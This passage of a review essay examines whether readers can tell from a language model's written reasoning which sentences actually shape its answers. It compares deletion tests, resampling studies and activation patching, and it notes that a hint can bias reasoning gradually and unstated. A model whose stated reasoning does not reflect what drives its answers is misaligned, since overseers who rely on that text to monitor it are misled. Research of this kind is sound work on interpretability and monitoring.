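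When the participants read plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of the errors that the researchers had planted. A reader can find a planted error by checking the text against the problem, but that check doesn't show what influenced the model.

### What the deletions changed

Levy and colleagues print several of the questions on which most participants agreed. The table shows four where the most common choice was wrong, with some sentences shortened:

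| Target sentence | Most common choice | Sentence that mattered | New sentence after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | Repairs raised the house's value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value..." |
| Does Carla lose her download progress? | The computer restarts 40% of the way through | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
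| "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
| If Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 × 20 | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | If I can find Charleston's number, I can find Toulouse's |

In the third row, the model had already calculated that 16 glasses cost $64. Deleting "Okay, let's see" from the start of the text made the model move towards its conclusion instead of questioning the result. The deletion changed the next sentence, but there is no sign that it changed the answer.

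Even some of the dependencies that participants identified correctly look minor. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed the target from dividing 16 by 4 to multiplying 16 by 0.25, and both give 4.

The researchers define influence by its effect on the next sentence and never measure whether a deletion changes the final answer. They call the ability to identify such influences a necessary condition for understanding the model's process from its text. That seems too strong, because a reader could correctly understand that a model got 540 metres by multiplying 3 by 3 by 60 without knowing that "let me break this down" affected which sentence came next. The paper does not address this objection, which is the most serious one to the study.

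Levy and colleagues might reply that readers fail to appreciate the influence of filler. *State over Tokens* raises the possibility that a model doesn't use words as its readers do. If so, "Okay, let's see" could carry information that an English speaker wouldn't find in it. That's possible, but the examples don't require it, since a model that has already announced a plan may simply be less likely to announce one again.

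A related problem in the Carla example is that the deletion may only have delayed the question about her progress. After the researchers deleted the sentence about breaking the problem into parts, the model wrote nearly the same thing again, and the question might have come a sentence or two later. Their rule against deleting the sentence directly before the target prevents the most obvious cases, but it does not rule this out.

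Repeated information causes the opposite problem. The fact that Charleston has four times as many sheep appears in the problem, in the sentence that participants chose and just before the target. Deleting one copy leaves the others, so the test can miss the fact's influence. Repetition can't explain the whole result, though, because Seattle's 20 sheep are also mentioned more than once, and deleting the sentence about them did matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly solves the repetition problem by testing whether changing the numbers in a step affects the answer, both when the earlier steps are intact and when their numbers have been changed too.

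Temperature 0 removes random variation but hides how large an effect is. If a model gives one sentence a probability of 51% and another 49%, almost any deletion could make the second more likely. The test would count this as a dependency, but a reader could not reasonably predict it.

The researchers discuss two other limits. They chose easy problems so that participants could follow the maths, and they expect similar results elsewhere but didn't test this. They also acknowledge that asking participants to pick one influential sentence out of four simplifies a more complicated set of influences. They think this made the test easier, because finding one dependency is easier than finding them all. The true gap between readers and models may therefore be larger. That argument is reasonable if the answer key is sound, but an easier format doesn't help if the key contains accidental effects.

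### Measuring the effect on the answer

Resampling avoids several of these problems. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) had a model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. The study excluded runs where the model replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same, then compared the final answers. This comparison measures how much a sentence changes the probability of each answer, not just whether it changes the next sentence.

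In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence gave a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which made the right answer, 19, much more likely. Across 20 reasoning texts, sentences that gave plans or expressed doubt affected the answer more than calculations did. A reader who skips these sentences as padding would miss some of the most important ones, which partly supports Levy and colleagues.

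A model may also bring back a deleted idea much later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text and counted how many attempts this took. Some planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone, so a single deletion would have underestimated their effects. The researchers also found that when a hint biased a model's reasoning, the bias usually built up gradually over many sentences. In such cases, there is no good answer to the question of which one sentence mattered.

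Many sentences in a model's reasoning have no effect on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up to the test with human readers, using language models as the readers. To measure how much each step changed the probability that a model would reach its original answer, they reran the model 50 times from each point. In one geometry solution, two steps began by suggesting that the model had made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

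Only about 2% of steps counted as consequential, meaning that they very likely changed the probability by more than 10 points. Consequential steps were less common on easy problems, including those from GSM8K, the collection Levy and colleagues used. This strengthens the suspicion that many of the influences in their answer key had little effect on the final answer.

Du and colleagues also estimated the best score that any reader could achieve, given the random error in the measurements. The test with human readers had no such ceiling. The score measures how well a reader ranks consequential steps above the others, and guessing gets about 0.02:

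| | Solutions with a wrong final answer | Solutions with a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language models trained for the task | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Best achievable score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Untrained language models did even worse. Trained models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the decisive step was often the one where the model stated its final answer, which was an easy clue. On right answers, the trained models recovered only a small part of what was measurable.

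This supports Levy and colleagues' broad conclusion better than their own test does, because the measure concerns the answer and the ceiling shows that the task was possible. However, the readers were not people, and a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would almost always have written it anyway.

### When the stated steps do carry the answer

Stated steps matter much more when a model can't easily reach the answer without them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of invented facts and questions that required two to six lookups, each depending on the one before. The models wrote down each result. The researchers then replaced a model's internal activity at one step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result.

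In 76.9% of cases with Qwen3-4B, replacing a reasoning step with an altered one changed the final answer to exactly the one the altered step implied. The same replacement at random positions did so in only about 11% of cases. A reader who assumed the answer depended on the stated steps would usually have been right.

Editing the text instead of the internal activity changed the answer in 88.2% of cases, so tests that only edit text may overstate how much a model relies on its stated steps. The gap between the two methods was 20 points for questions with two lookups and 7 points for those with six. Unlike a change to internal activity, a text edit also leaves the altered word in the input for the model to process again.

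As the number of lookups rose from two to six, the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B's answers depended on its stated steps fell from 68% to 30%. The rate for the larger Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers included only runs with a correct answer in the required format, so both models would have written nearly the same steps for a six-lookup question. A reader would have had almost no way to tell that the larger model's answer usually depended on those steps and the smaller model's usually didn't.
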